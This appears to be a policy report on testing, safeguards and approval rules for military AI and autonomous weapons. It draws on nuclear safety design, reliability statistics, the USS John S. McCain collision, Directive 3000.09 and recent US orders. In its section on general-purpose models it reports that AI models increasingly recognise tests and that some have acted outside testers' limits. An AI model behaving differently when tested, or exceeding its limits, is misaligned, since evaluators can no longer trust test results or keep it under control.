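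Four safeguards are much weaker than they look if one event can disable most of them. Similarly, Rowan points out that risk assessments understate the danger if they multiply the probabilities of connected failures as if they were independent.

Modern American warheads are designed to prevent detonation in a violent accident. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes a barrier around the parts needed for detonation, which keeps out stray electricity such as lightning. Power can enter only through two switches called stronglinks, each of which responds only to its own complex pattern of pulses. A person must enter one pattern, which the weapon does not store. The other comes from sensors that detect the expected flight path. The system also contains "weaklinks", parts that the weapon needs to detonate but that fail at relatively low heat or force. A fire should therefore disable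 the weapon before it destroys the barrier.

The official requirement is that an accident have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a nuclear explosion. Jason Weaver, a Sandia engineer, argues that such figures are credible without underground nuclear tests because the safety features are passive. A melted weaklink works without power, software or a correct decision.

The armed forces were slow to act on the Goldsboro crash. Arms Control Wonk (2013) recounts that they kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air until 1968, when another B-52 crashed in Greenland. In the mid-1970s Sandia experts identified four types of weapon that needed urgent attention, and a review completed about a decade later still listed all four as a concern. Luck as well as design therefore helped prevent an accidental nuclear explosion in those years.

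AI weapons could use a stronglink, as nuclear warheads do. If a drone's firing circuit needs a pattern that only a person can supply, a fault in the targeting software can't fire the weapon on the runway. But once someone supplies the pattern, the drone is armed and the software may still choose the wrong target. Warhead designers had an easier problem because they needed to prevent only one event and could separate the parts that caused it from everything else.

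### What limits cost and who can remove them

Safety features can stop a weapon from working when its owner needs it. Nuclear designers call this the "always/never" problem, because the weapon must always detonate on a valid order and never otherwise. *Eric Schlosser and the Illusion of Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a review in The Nation, describes a safety device for the warhead on Polaris submarine missiles that turned out to prevent the warhead from firing at all. For most of the Cold War, though, the military more often favoured "always" over "never".

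That preference is understandable, because a drone that turns back at a boundary may let a rocket launcher escape and fire on a town. Enemies will also look for the limits. They can park just outside the permitted area, wait for the authorisation to expire, or jam one of two sensors that must agree. Commanders can make this harder by varying the limits between missions, but then someone may enter the wrong ones.

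Under such pressure, an armed force may remove its own limits. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the air force had set the unlock codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that they would not delay a launch. The air force denies it. Software changes can be less visible, since one update can raise a cap or redraw a boundary on every drone in a fleet. A saboteur could do the same. A partial remedy, used on the X-62A, is to keep the monitor separate from the software that engineers change every day. A physical limit, such as a magazine that holds only four missiles, is even harder to alter remotely.

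Danzig accepts that nuclear weapons were easier to contain than AI will be. He told Breaking Defense that nuclear weapons cannot copy themselves or change their own controlling code. A stolen warhead still has its locks, and the thief needs rare materials to build another, whereas a stolen targeting model can be run on any number of drones without the original limits. Limits in the launcher or firing circuit still restrain the owner's weapons, which is where accidents and unforeseen interactions begin. A cyber weapon has no launcher, and anyone who captures a copy and understands its code can change an expiry date built into it.

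## How much can testing show before a system is used?

Testing shows how a system behaves under the conditions testers choose. It can find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and it is the main way to learn whether a built-in limit works. It is much less able to show that a rare failure won't happen, or how the system will behave when an enemy chooses the conditions.

### From simulation to trials with crews

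Testers often begin with simulation, because a computer can fly a virtual drone through thousands of missions overnight. The results depend on what programmers include, so if they leave out smoke, testers won't learn whether the drone gets lost in it. Range trials use real hardware on a closed site, but missiles are expensive, so testers can fire only a few. In red-teaming, specialists play the enemy and try to make the system fail, perhaps by disguising a truck as a rocket launcher. Finally, the soldiers or sailors who will use the system try it in conditions meant to resemble war.

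GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) explains that the US military groups tests by purpose. Developmental testing gives engineers feedback on the design. Operational testing evaluates whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, and live-fire testing examines how well it destroys targets and survives attack. Programmes have traditionally used the first small production batch for operational testing, so production has already begun by the time ordinary crews try the system in realistic conditions.

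### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of occasions, and each trial is independent of the others. Its chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of *p* that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Unless *n* is small, the answer is close to 3/*n*.

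| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% | 1,000 |
| 300 | about 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million | 0.01 |

After 300 trials without a failure, testers still can't rule out a failure rate of 1%, because a system that failed that often would pass all 300 about one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, but they would need more trials to show it. If the system failed once in the 300 trials, the highest rate they couldn't rule out would rise to about 1.6%. If engineers then fixed the fault, testers would, strictly speaking, have to start the count again because they would be testing a new version.

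The last row matches the accident standard for American nuclear warheads. Warhead designers use physics, rather than three million trials, to show that they meet it. Engineers have no comparable physical law to predict how a neural network will label a photograph.

Even the 3/*n* rule is optimistic. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes that this simple approach assumes every run has the same probability of failure. Suppose testers fly 300 missions but use only ten scenarios, 30 times each, and the software always behaves the same way in a given scenario. They have tested only ten cases, and ten cases without a failure give an upper bound of about 26% on the probability of failure.

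### When war does not resemble the trials

The bound applies only if the trials are a fair sample of how people will use the system. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes the usual method, in which testers divide the conditions of use into groups and estimate how often each will occur. The overall failure rate is then

*p*₁*f*₁ + *p*₂*f*₂ + …

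where *p* is each group's share of use and *f* is the failure rate within it.

Suppose recognition software fails on 0.1% of missions in clear weather and 20% in snow. If 1% of its missions take place in snow, it fails on about 0.3% overall. In a winter war with snow on half the missions, it fails on about 10%. Trials with the earlier mix of weather might have given no warning, because only three in 300 would take place in snow, and the software would get through all three about half the time.

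Testers can update their estimates and run more trials when conditions change, but an enemy can change the conditions on purpose. An opponent who discovers that a system fails more often in snow will attack in snow whenever possible, so the average failure rate matters less than the worst one the enemy can bring about. Red-teaming is meant to find such weaknesses, but the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply when a red team finds nothing, because the team was searching for faults rather than sampling ordinary use, and the result depends on how inventive it was.

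Tests can also be too easy. *Machine Failing*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, describes trials of the Aegis combat system in which threats came only from a predictable area. Crews could tell that an attack was about to start when other aircraft left the range. Government auditors had gathered this evidence before the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an airliner, so they were not judging the trials in hindsight.

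Testers sometimes misjudge how their own side will use a system. In February 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software had grown while the battery ran continuously for about 100 hours. Ding reports that specialists knew of the error and had written a fix, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

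Software updates cause the opposite problem, since the conditions may stay the same while the system changes. Testers can rerun old trials on each new version, which will catch known faults that return but may miss new ones.

### Accidents that begin in the design office

Ding argues that many accidents later blamed on crews stem from how the military buys software. He criticises the "waterfall" method, in which officials write the requirements, contractors design and build the system, and users try it near the end. Designers may then produce confusing displays and miss hazards that a user would have spotted. When a late test reveals a hazard, a redesign may cost too much. *Machine Failing* cites one study of military aviation mishaps, which found that 70% to 90% of safety-relevant decisions are made at the concept stage.

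Ding examines the Vincennes and 2003 Patriot shootdowns, the McCain collision and, for contrast, a success from 2021. An engineer with combat experience argued unsuccessfully for an Aegis display showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. The engineer recalled that the navy reviewed the software specification in a single meeting of a few hours.

### The USS John S. McCain, 2017

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, the Alnic MC, near Singapore. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The destroyer's steering and engines worked throughout. It had a touch-screen navigation system that the US Navy had bought from Northrop Grumman, partly so that fewer sailors could run the bridge.

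A 2019 ProPublica investigation by Miller, Rose and colleagues reconstructed the collision. The system had issued 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering and many of them false. The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, no longer trusted it and often ran it in a backup mode that gave him more direct control. The normal mode required two sailors to confirm any transfer of steering between stations, but the backup mode let one station take control alone, so that sailors elsewhere could steer if an attack destroyed the bridge.

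After another false alarm at about 4:35 am, Sanchez ordered the backup mode. Some 45 minutes later he saw that the helmsman, who had steered the ship alone only six times before, was struggling to manage both steering and speed. He told a second sailor at the next station to take over the speed. The collision followed from a series of errors:

1. During the transfer, somebody accidentally moved the steering to the second station too. The screens named the station in control, but only in a small box of green text. At 5:20:39 the helmsman found that the wheel did nothing and called out a loss of steering.
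2. Sailors had to transfer the two propeller shafts separately, and this broke the link between their throttles. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the second sailor slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept driving, and the ship veered left.
3. An officer ordered sailors at the stern to take over the steering. They pressed a red emergency button, which gives control to whichever station presses it. A sailor on the bridge then pressed the button there, believing that it sent control to the stern. Steering changed hands three times in 16 seconds.
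4. The stern station finally got control and tried to turn right, but the tanker struck at 5:23:58, three minutes and 19 seconds after the helmsman's call.

The crew would probably have prevented the collision if they had pressed the red button at the helm when the steering seemed to fail, according to National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) findings reprinted by PassageMaker. But the chief petty officer responsible for training had received at most an hour's instruction, and the written procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control.

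Investigators divided the blame differently from Ding. NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as the navy's poor oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The board separately found that the touch-screen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors". The navy responded mostly by punishing individuals. It charged Sanchez with homicide, then dropped the charge when he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The chief petty officer pleaded guilty to the same offence. Miller and colleagues found no known consequences for anyone who had developed or deployed the system. The navy also told crews on every destroyer with the system to have one sailor steer and another control speed, the same division of tasks Sanchez had ordered that night.

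The navy then surveyed its crews, and their most common request was for physical throttles, according to USNI News' *Navy reverting DDGs back to physical throttles after fleet rejects touchscreen controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis summarised it as "just give us the throttles that we can use". In August 2019 the navy announced that it would put physical throttles back on destroyers with the touch-screen system, starting in 2020. The work has been slow. *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, 2023) describes sailors practising on the new controls ashore because their ship would not get them until the following year.

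Ding had seen no evidence that the redesign would draw on users' views. The navy's trainers told Sullivan that they had made upgrades based on feedback, and one officer said the new software reflected the crew's requests. These accounts partly resolve Ding's doubt, but by then 15 years had passed since the first contract.

### What earlier feedback could have changed

An afternoon of testing with a mock-up would probably have revealed several of the McCain's problems. Designers could have asked ordinary sailors to transfer the speed controls in a darkened room, then asked them who was steering and what the red button did. *Machine Failing* reports that the modernisation effort did not consult even the navy's own experts on how people use machines.

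Sailors discovered faults once the system was at sea. Technicians sometimes disabled the touch screens so that a stray tap would not move the rudder. In 2014 officials learned that one component malfunctioned when it tracked more than 150 ships, and they told crews to delete some of the tracks. Yet an official told Miller and colleagues that the navy's database of problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning the navigation system until 2018. Crews had worked around the faults, so the designers had little reason to fix them.

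Users can be wrong about safety too. Sanchez preferred the backup mode because it felt familiar, but that mode removed the safeguard that would have stopped the accidental transfer. Designers who simply gave captains what they asked for might have made it the standard mode. Feedback is more useful when designers also watch how people use the controls.

Ding's successful case is flight-planning software from Kessel Run, a US Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles with their users. In August 2021 the air force used it to schedule the evacuation of more than 120,000 people from Kabul. When the number of flights overloaded the program, engineers consulted its users and made several fixes within 12 hours. Ding concedes that this was a single operation, and that a mistake, which might have left an aircraft without a refuelling tanker, would have been less dangerous than a mistaken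 missile launch.

Three accidents and one success can show how poor feedback contributes to accidents, but not how often it does. To estimate that, Ding would need to know how many systems built by the waterfall method never caused a serious accident. Short development cycles also have a drawback, since each new version goes through fewer trials. A force could revise displays and planning tools every week while changing the software that fires a weapon much less often.

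The Pentagon has been slow to require early feedback. GAO found that the department's policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not require testers to be involved early or users to give continuing input. The department fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to a letter from Democratic lawmakers to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

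### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

Testers can list the few labels that a vehicle-recognition program can give. A general-purpose model can answer almost any request in almost any words, and staff will find uses for it that nobody tested. Even a narrow task has too many variations to test them all. If ten features of a mission can each take five values, there are nearly ten million combinations, and 300 trials cover about 0.003% of them.

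The models also change quickly. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy calls for deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release. Showing a failure rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 100 a day over that period. A computer can put 3,000 questions to a model in far less than 30 days, but someone still has to judge whether each recommended target was a good one. Trials with real staff also can't run much faster than the staff can work.

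More trials may not help if a model can tell it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test could pass 3,000 trials, and the results would show only how it behaves in tests. Some models have also acted outside the limits that testers set for them. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by using real messages and images from past operations, but they can't easily prove that the model didn't recognise the test. An armed force would therefore have to keep checking the model's behaviour after deployment.

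### The Pentagon's shrunken test office

The armed services run most of their own operational tests. An independent Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, approves plans for the largest programmes and judges whether the tests were adequate. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons that worked badly, including the M16 rifle in Vietnam.

The office has recovered only a little since Hegseth's cuts. Before them, it had 106 filled civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Hegseth cut it to 30 posts, and it had grown back to 45 by January 2026, according to tables in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The land warfare team was cut from 19 posts to four, then regained one. The cyber team ended up with nine of its original ten. In his memo, Hegseth justified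 the cuts as a way to remove redundant work and save $300 million a year.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to oversee, sometimes in fields they did not know. One of the gaps in their expertise was electronic warfare, which matters for any drone that an enemy may try to jam. The office also lost access to test data for about two months when the Pentagon stopped work on a support contract. The news site Military Times (2026) reports that the office closed its directorate for emerging technologies.

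New weapons are increasingly acquired through a fast-track route called the middle tier of acquisition. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to watch these programmes more closely, but in February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of about 110. Staff fear that the services could use this route to avoid realistic tests, though GAO did not report a case of this.

Outsiders now have less chance to check. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed all its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to Senator Warren's office. Congress and the public could learn from those reports which weapons had failed their tests and why. The cuts leave fewer independent people able to notice if the services are testing badly, though they do not prove that this is happening.

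### What testers find and what operators find

Testers can repeat a situation until a fault appears, and the fault need not kill anyone. An operator sees each situation only once and usually has less time to think, but sees it under real conditions.

| Kind of error | Before use | During use |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in one of every 20 uses | 60 trials have a 95% chance of showing it | Crews soon meet it, perhaps with live weapons |
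| A fault in one of every 10,000 uses | 300 trials have a 3% chance of showing it | A large force will eventually meet it, but the crew involved may not recognise it |
| A confusing control | Trials with ordinary crews can reveal it | The person it confuses is badly placed to catch it |
| A new enemy trick | A red team may think of it | An operator may notice that the picture makes no sense |
| An outdated record of a building | Tests of the software alone will miss it | A reviewer with a recent photograph can catch it |

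Testing protects against common faults and bad controls better than an operator does, but an operator with time and independent evidence is more likely to catch an error specific to one place and day. Neither protects reliably against a rare fault in a fast weapon, so for such faults a force depends more on limits that cap the damage.

Operators also depend on testers to tell them how a system fails. *Machine Failing* notes that operational tests before 2003 had shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or added it to the crews' training, so the crew that shot down the British Tornado had never learned to doubt the system when it identified an anti-radiation missile.

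## What can a defence ministry require of itself?

Testing protects people only if someone acts on the results, as the Patriot's uncorrected fault showed. A defence ministry can write rules that name the officials who must examine a new system, list what they must check, and block the programme until they approve it. The main US rule of this kind is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version.

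### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The directive covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. All must go through realistic testing, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

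Unless an autonomous weapon falls into an exempt category, senior officials must approve it twice, once before formal development begins and again before it reaches the troops. The under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

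At the first review, officials check that the design allows for human judgment and takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that a test plan and a preliminary legal review exist. By the second review, tests must have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to defeat it, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

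An approval lapses if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A drone approved to hunt tanks in a desert would presumably need a new review before it hunted rocket launchers in a city. The directive does not define how much change is substantial, so if a weapon's AI model changed every month, the ministry would have to decide each time whether the weapon needed a new review.

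It also sets no numerical safety standard. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. Unlike the designers of nuclear warheads, the officials who approve an autonomous weapon decide for themselves what risk is acceptable.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase it does not define. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) cites a 2016 statement at the United Nations in which the United States explained that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level changes with the environment. The right level also depends on the weapon's function, the time available and the ways the weapon might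 fail.

The phrase does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing where and when to switch a weapon on. Requiring approval for each attack would rule out the fastest missile defences and let an enemy stop drones by jamming their communications.

Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that according to the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities, but the directive does not require a human in the loop.

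The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* argues that the directive could make it easier to develop these weapons. That is a fair point, since an approval procedure exists partly to let some weapons pass. For each weapon, the reviewers could record what level of judgment they considered appropriate and why, so that an investigator could later hold them to it. A single definition of "appropriate" would not work, because a level of judgment that suits a missile battery would be far too low for a planned attack on a warehouse.

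### Which systems avoid the review

Many of the systems that have caused harm, or could cause it, would never go to the senior officials for review. The classifications below follow from the directive's text, but the Pentagon might classify some systems differently.

| System | Status under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches a district and attacks any rocket launcher it finds | Autonomous weapon | Twice |
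| Drone that steers itself to a vehicle its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous weapon | None |
| Patriot battery in automatic mode, defending a base under supervision | Exempt defensive weapon | None |
| Targeting software such as Maven | Probably not a weapon system | Outside the directive |
| Computer worm such as Stuxnet | Cyber capability | Outside the directive |
| Naval mine | Mine | Outside the directive |

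The exemption for defensive weapons applies when an operator can intervene, the targets are equipment rather than people, and the attack is too fast or too large to handle otherwise. This makes sense for an established system that protects a crew from missiles, but the Patriot that shot down the F-18 was also in automatic mode. An exempt weapon must still be tested and its operators trained, but the three officials do not have to confirm that this has been done.

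The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can also move during an attack. The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. Tan imagines a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not specify whether the swarm may then search for them one by one. If it may, a weapon that never had a senior review will choose among the tanks it finds.

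The directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapons matters more after the Minab school strike. Whatever part Maven played, the directive did not require a senior official to examine the software or the age of the records it drew on. Tan adds that it is unclear how the directive would classify AI agents that plan and carry out a series of actions. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles apply more widely, but they don't require a comparable pair of reviews.

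### Britain's wider rule

Britain's Ministry of Defence set broader rules in Joint Service Publication 936, its 2024 rulebook on dependable AI, which covers all AI in defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life, and defence organisations must name a senior officer responsible for AI. A British equivalent of Maven would therefore need an ethical risk assessment that the American directive does not require.

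Britain doesn't require a person to approve each attack either. Under its 2022 policy, "context-appropriate human involvement" can mean live supervision or limits that people set beforehand. The policy's broader scope leaves reviewers less time for each system, because they must consider office software as well as weapons. Like the Pentagon, the British ministry can change its own policy.

### Six questions to ask before starting

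Directive 3000.09 is meant to establish whether a weapon will do what its commander intends. It does not cover what happens once somebody else has the weapon, which is mainly what the checklist that Jason Matheny used at IARPA, reproduced by Danzig in *Technology Roulette*, is about.

Suppose a laboratory proposes an AI program that finds flaws in the software controlling ships' engines and uses them to stop the engines. The directive would not cover this program because it is a cyber capability. The table paraphrases Matheny's questions and gives invented answers for this example.

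| Question | Answer for the engine program |
|---|---|
| How long would a major rival need to turn it into a weapon after learning of it? How long would a well-funded terrorist group need? | Perhaps six months for the rival and three years for the group, or much less with a stolen copy |
| If someone leaked, stole or copied it, would the United States regret having developed it? Would any lead last? | Probably, because American ships use similar engines. The lead would end once rivals repaired their software |
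| How might foreign intelligence misread the programme, and what would reduce that risk? | A rival that found it in a port's network might expect an attack. The team could test it only on its own engines |
| Can defences come first, or at the same time? | Yes. The program can find flaws in American ships for engineers to repair |
| Can designers make it harder to steal, copy or mass-produce? | Partly. They can build it for one engine model and keep it on guarded computers, but code is easy to copy |
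| Which red-team exercises would help to answer these questions, and whose opinion would carry weight? | Security researchers could try to steal it, and engine makers could try to turn it against American ships |

These answers suggest first building the part that finds flaws, then repairing American ships, and only then deciding whether to build the part that stops engines. A theft would do less damage once the ships are repaired. The laboratory can still easily choose this order because it has not yet spent its budget or promised the navy a weapon.

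However, the checklist has no pass mark. A manager who wants the programme to go ahead can estimate that a rival would need ten years, and nobody can prove the estimate wrong for some time. The red-team question offers some protection against this if the people who answer it have no stake in the programme.

### The June 2026 order

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) to speed up the use of AI in national security. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and tells agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay". It also cancels a 2024 memorandum and the associated guidance, which had listed prohibited uses of AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to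 constitutional rights and privacy.

The order does require agencies to adopt AI that is reliable and controllable, and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. It gave officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and it calls for a national security test range if there is money for one. These requirements are sensible, but the Pentagon's independent test office has lost most of its staff since early 2025.

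The order also gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required him to review it every year. In late July, Tan described the review as still in progress. No new version appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest that outsiders can read. The Pentagon may have changed its practice without publishing anything. Lawmakers may know more, because a 2023 law requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

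### The dispute with Anthropic

A supplier can also set limits through its contract. In early 2026 Anthropic wanted to keep its bans on the military using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons. The Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and objected to a private company deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out.

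The talks failed in late February. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for spying or sabotage. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate risk designation while it considered the case. Anthropic could then work with other agencies but remained excluded from Pentagon contracts. Neither ruling settled the legal questions.

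The June order names no company, but its rules favour the government on the general question. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their staff depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the order's policies.

The government has a good reason for the first demand. If a supplier could switch off targeting software during a battle, the armed force would no longer fully control its own operation, and a saboteur inside the supplier could also switch the software off. A restriction agreed in advance is less dangerous because commanders know about it and can plan around it. Such a restriction is weak protection, since the Pentagon can buy from a competitor that imposes fewer restrictions, and voters have no say in what a company forbids. But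 it was one of the few limits on military AI that the Pentagon could not waive by itself.

### What Congress has proposed

Congress could write limits that the Pentagon cannot waive. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons and military AI to its draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of them to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

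The draft would turn the directive's review process into law. It would also say more about what human judgment requires:

- Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and must receive enough data to monitor it.
- The system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets.
- The Pentagon must collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
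- AI must not make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

According to NOTUS, the draft would also forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. This ban would cover decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 leaves out, but the draft again does not specify what that judgment should involve. The required records could help investigators work out what part software played in a strike like the one on Minab.

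The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the military down. It also made the test office responsible for ensuring that the systems work against an enemy who adapts, although the administration had proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds.

The House passed its version of the act on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that negotiators had agreed. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a section on the availability of the test office's annual reports. The office had removed those reports from its website by July. The guardrails were still a proposal then, on 8 December, and any that the negotiators kept will bind the Pentagon only after both chambers pass the text and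 it becomes law.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned NOTUS that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. This is a better argument against writing technical details into law than against requiring records or a way to stop a weapon. Those two requirements should remain useful whatever model the weapon runs on.

### Delay and waivers

Officials who want fewer reviews say an enemy won't wait for them. An article in Lawfare reports that some Pentagon leaders treated the 2012 directive as a bureaucratic barrier to autonomous systems, partly because its scope was unclear. The 2023 revision was meant to clear up this confusion. The pressure for speed has grown since then. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who refused to accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".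 The Pentagon also wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to start operating by October 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation, Hegseth is expected to delegate the powers he already has, according to the memo.

Delaying a weapon can lead to deaths. Suppose a review delays an attack drone by three months, and four soldiers die each month because they don't have it. The delay leads to 12 deaths. If an unreviewed drone might attack a friendly column and kill 60 people, the review saves more lives than the delay loses only if it lowers the chance of that attack by more than 20 percentage points. Few reviews could lower the chance of a single accident that much. But if the same fault would cause four such attacks before anyone grounded the fleet, a reduction of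 just over five points would be enough. Officials can also shorten the delay by doing most of the review while engineers are still developing the weapon. The directive already exempts many of the defensive weapons that troops need most urgently.

Critics doubt that the rule protects anyone when it matters. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the two senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The requirements for testing, legal review and room for human judgment would still apply, but the senior officials would no longer have to confirm that the armed service building the weapon had met them. Hegseth's new waiver board could in principle go further, because the directive is not a law.

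Secrecy makes it hard to know how often the reviews happen. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through one. According to Breaking Defense (2023), this could be because no proposed weapon had met the criteria or because those that did had received waivers. Later that year, officials would not discuss which weapons had been or would be reviewed, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to report periodically to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, but that does not make the reports public.

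Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, though he would like Congress to set out in law the human role in decisions to use force. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that don't kill their own troops, but less reason to worry about dangers that appear only after a weapon has spread or that fall mainly on foreign civilians.

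A waiver can be useful in a real emergency if it expires and someone outside the programme learns of it. The June order already has such a rule for suppliers. An agency can get an exception of up to a year to keep a contract the order would otherwise end, but it must report the exception in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. Directive 3000.09 sets no time limit or reporting duty for waivers of the senior reviews for autonomous weapons.

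## How can armed forces prepare for failures they do not prevent?

Some failures will get past every review, test and built-in limit. Danzig wants the US military to shift some of its planning effort from enemy attacks to such accidents. The preparations overlap, since an army needs spare fuel whether a missile or a software fault has closed its main port. But a faulty program, unlike a missile strike, may go unnoticed because its output still looks normal. Planners therefore have to decide in advance how staff will detect the failure, isolate the system, carry on without it, tell the people affected and find the cause.

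### A supply system that sends the wrong orders

Suppose an AI system issues 2,000 supply orders a day to an army's units across a theatre of war. After a software update, it confuses the codes for some depots in 2% of the orders. Forty orders a day now send fuel to units that already have plenty, or artillery shells to a field hospital. Each order names a real unit and a plausible quantity, and the system's screens show every delivery as on schedule.

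To detect the fault, someone has to compare the orders with information from outside the system. If 2% of orders are bad, and clerks pick 50 orders at random each day and telephone the units to ask what they need, the clerks have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding at least one bad order on the first day. The chance that they have found one rises to 95% by the end of the third day, when the system has already issued 120 bad orders.

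A duty officer then needs the authority to disconnect the system without waiting for a general. Disconnecting it stops new orders but not the trucks already on the road, and a shipping program may have already used the bad data to load tomorrow's ships. Engineers should save the logs and a copy of the faulty version before they reinstall anything, or they may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

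Meanwhile, the army has to supply its units by hand. Units place 2,000 orders a day, but only 12 of the 40 clerks who used to process them remain, and each can handle 50 a day. If the clerks take orders as they come, the backlog grows by 1,400 a day and reaches 7,000 after five days. A repaired system that can issue 3,000 orders a day would need another week to clear it, because new orders keep arriving. The clerks can do much better if they know which 500 orders a day are urgent, such as those for blood and air-defence missiles, and send everyone else a standard delivery. Someone has to write the rules for urgent orders and standard deliveries before the failure and keep a copy outside the system.

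Staff also need to warn the units that received bad orders, the allies who share the depots and the company that built the system. They may even need to tell a rival. If the fault sends an ammunition convoy towards a tense border, the state on the other side could mistake it for preparations to attack. An explanation will arrive sooner if the two governments already have a channel for such messages.

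The confused codes explain only the technical fault. Investigators should also ask why the army installed the update everywhere on the same day, and why a clerk who saw an odd order told nobody. A paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (2020) notes that organisational failings contributed at least as much as technical ones to the best-investigated disasters, such as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

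### Palomares, 1966

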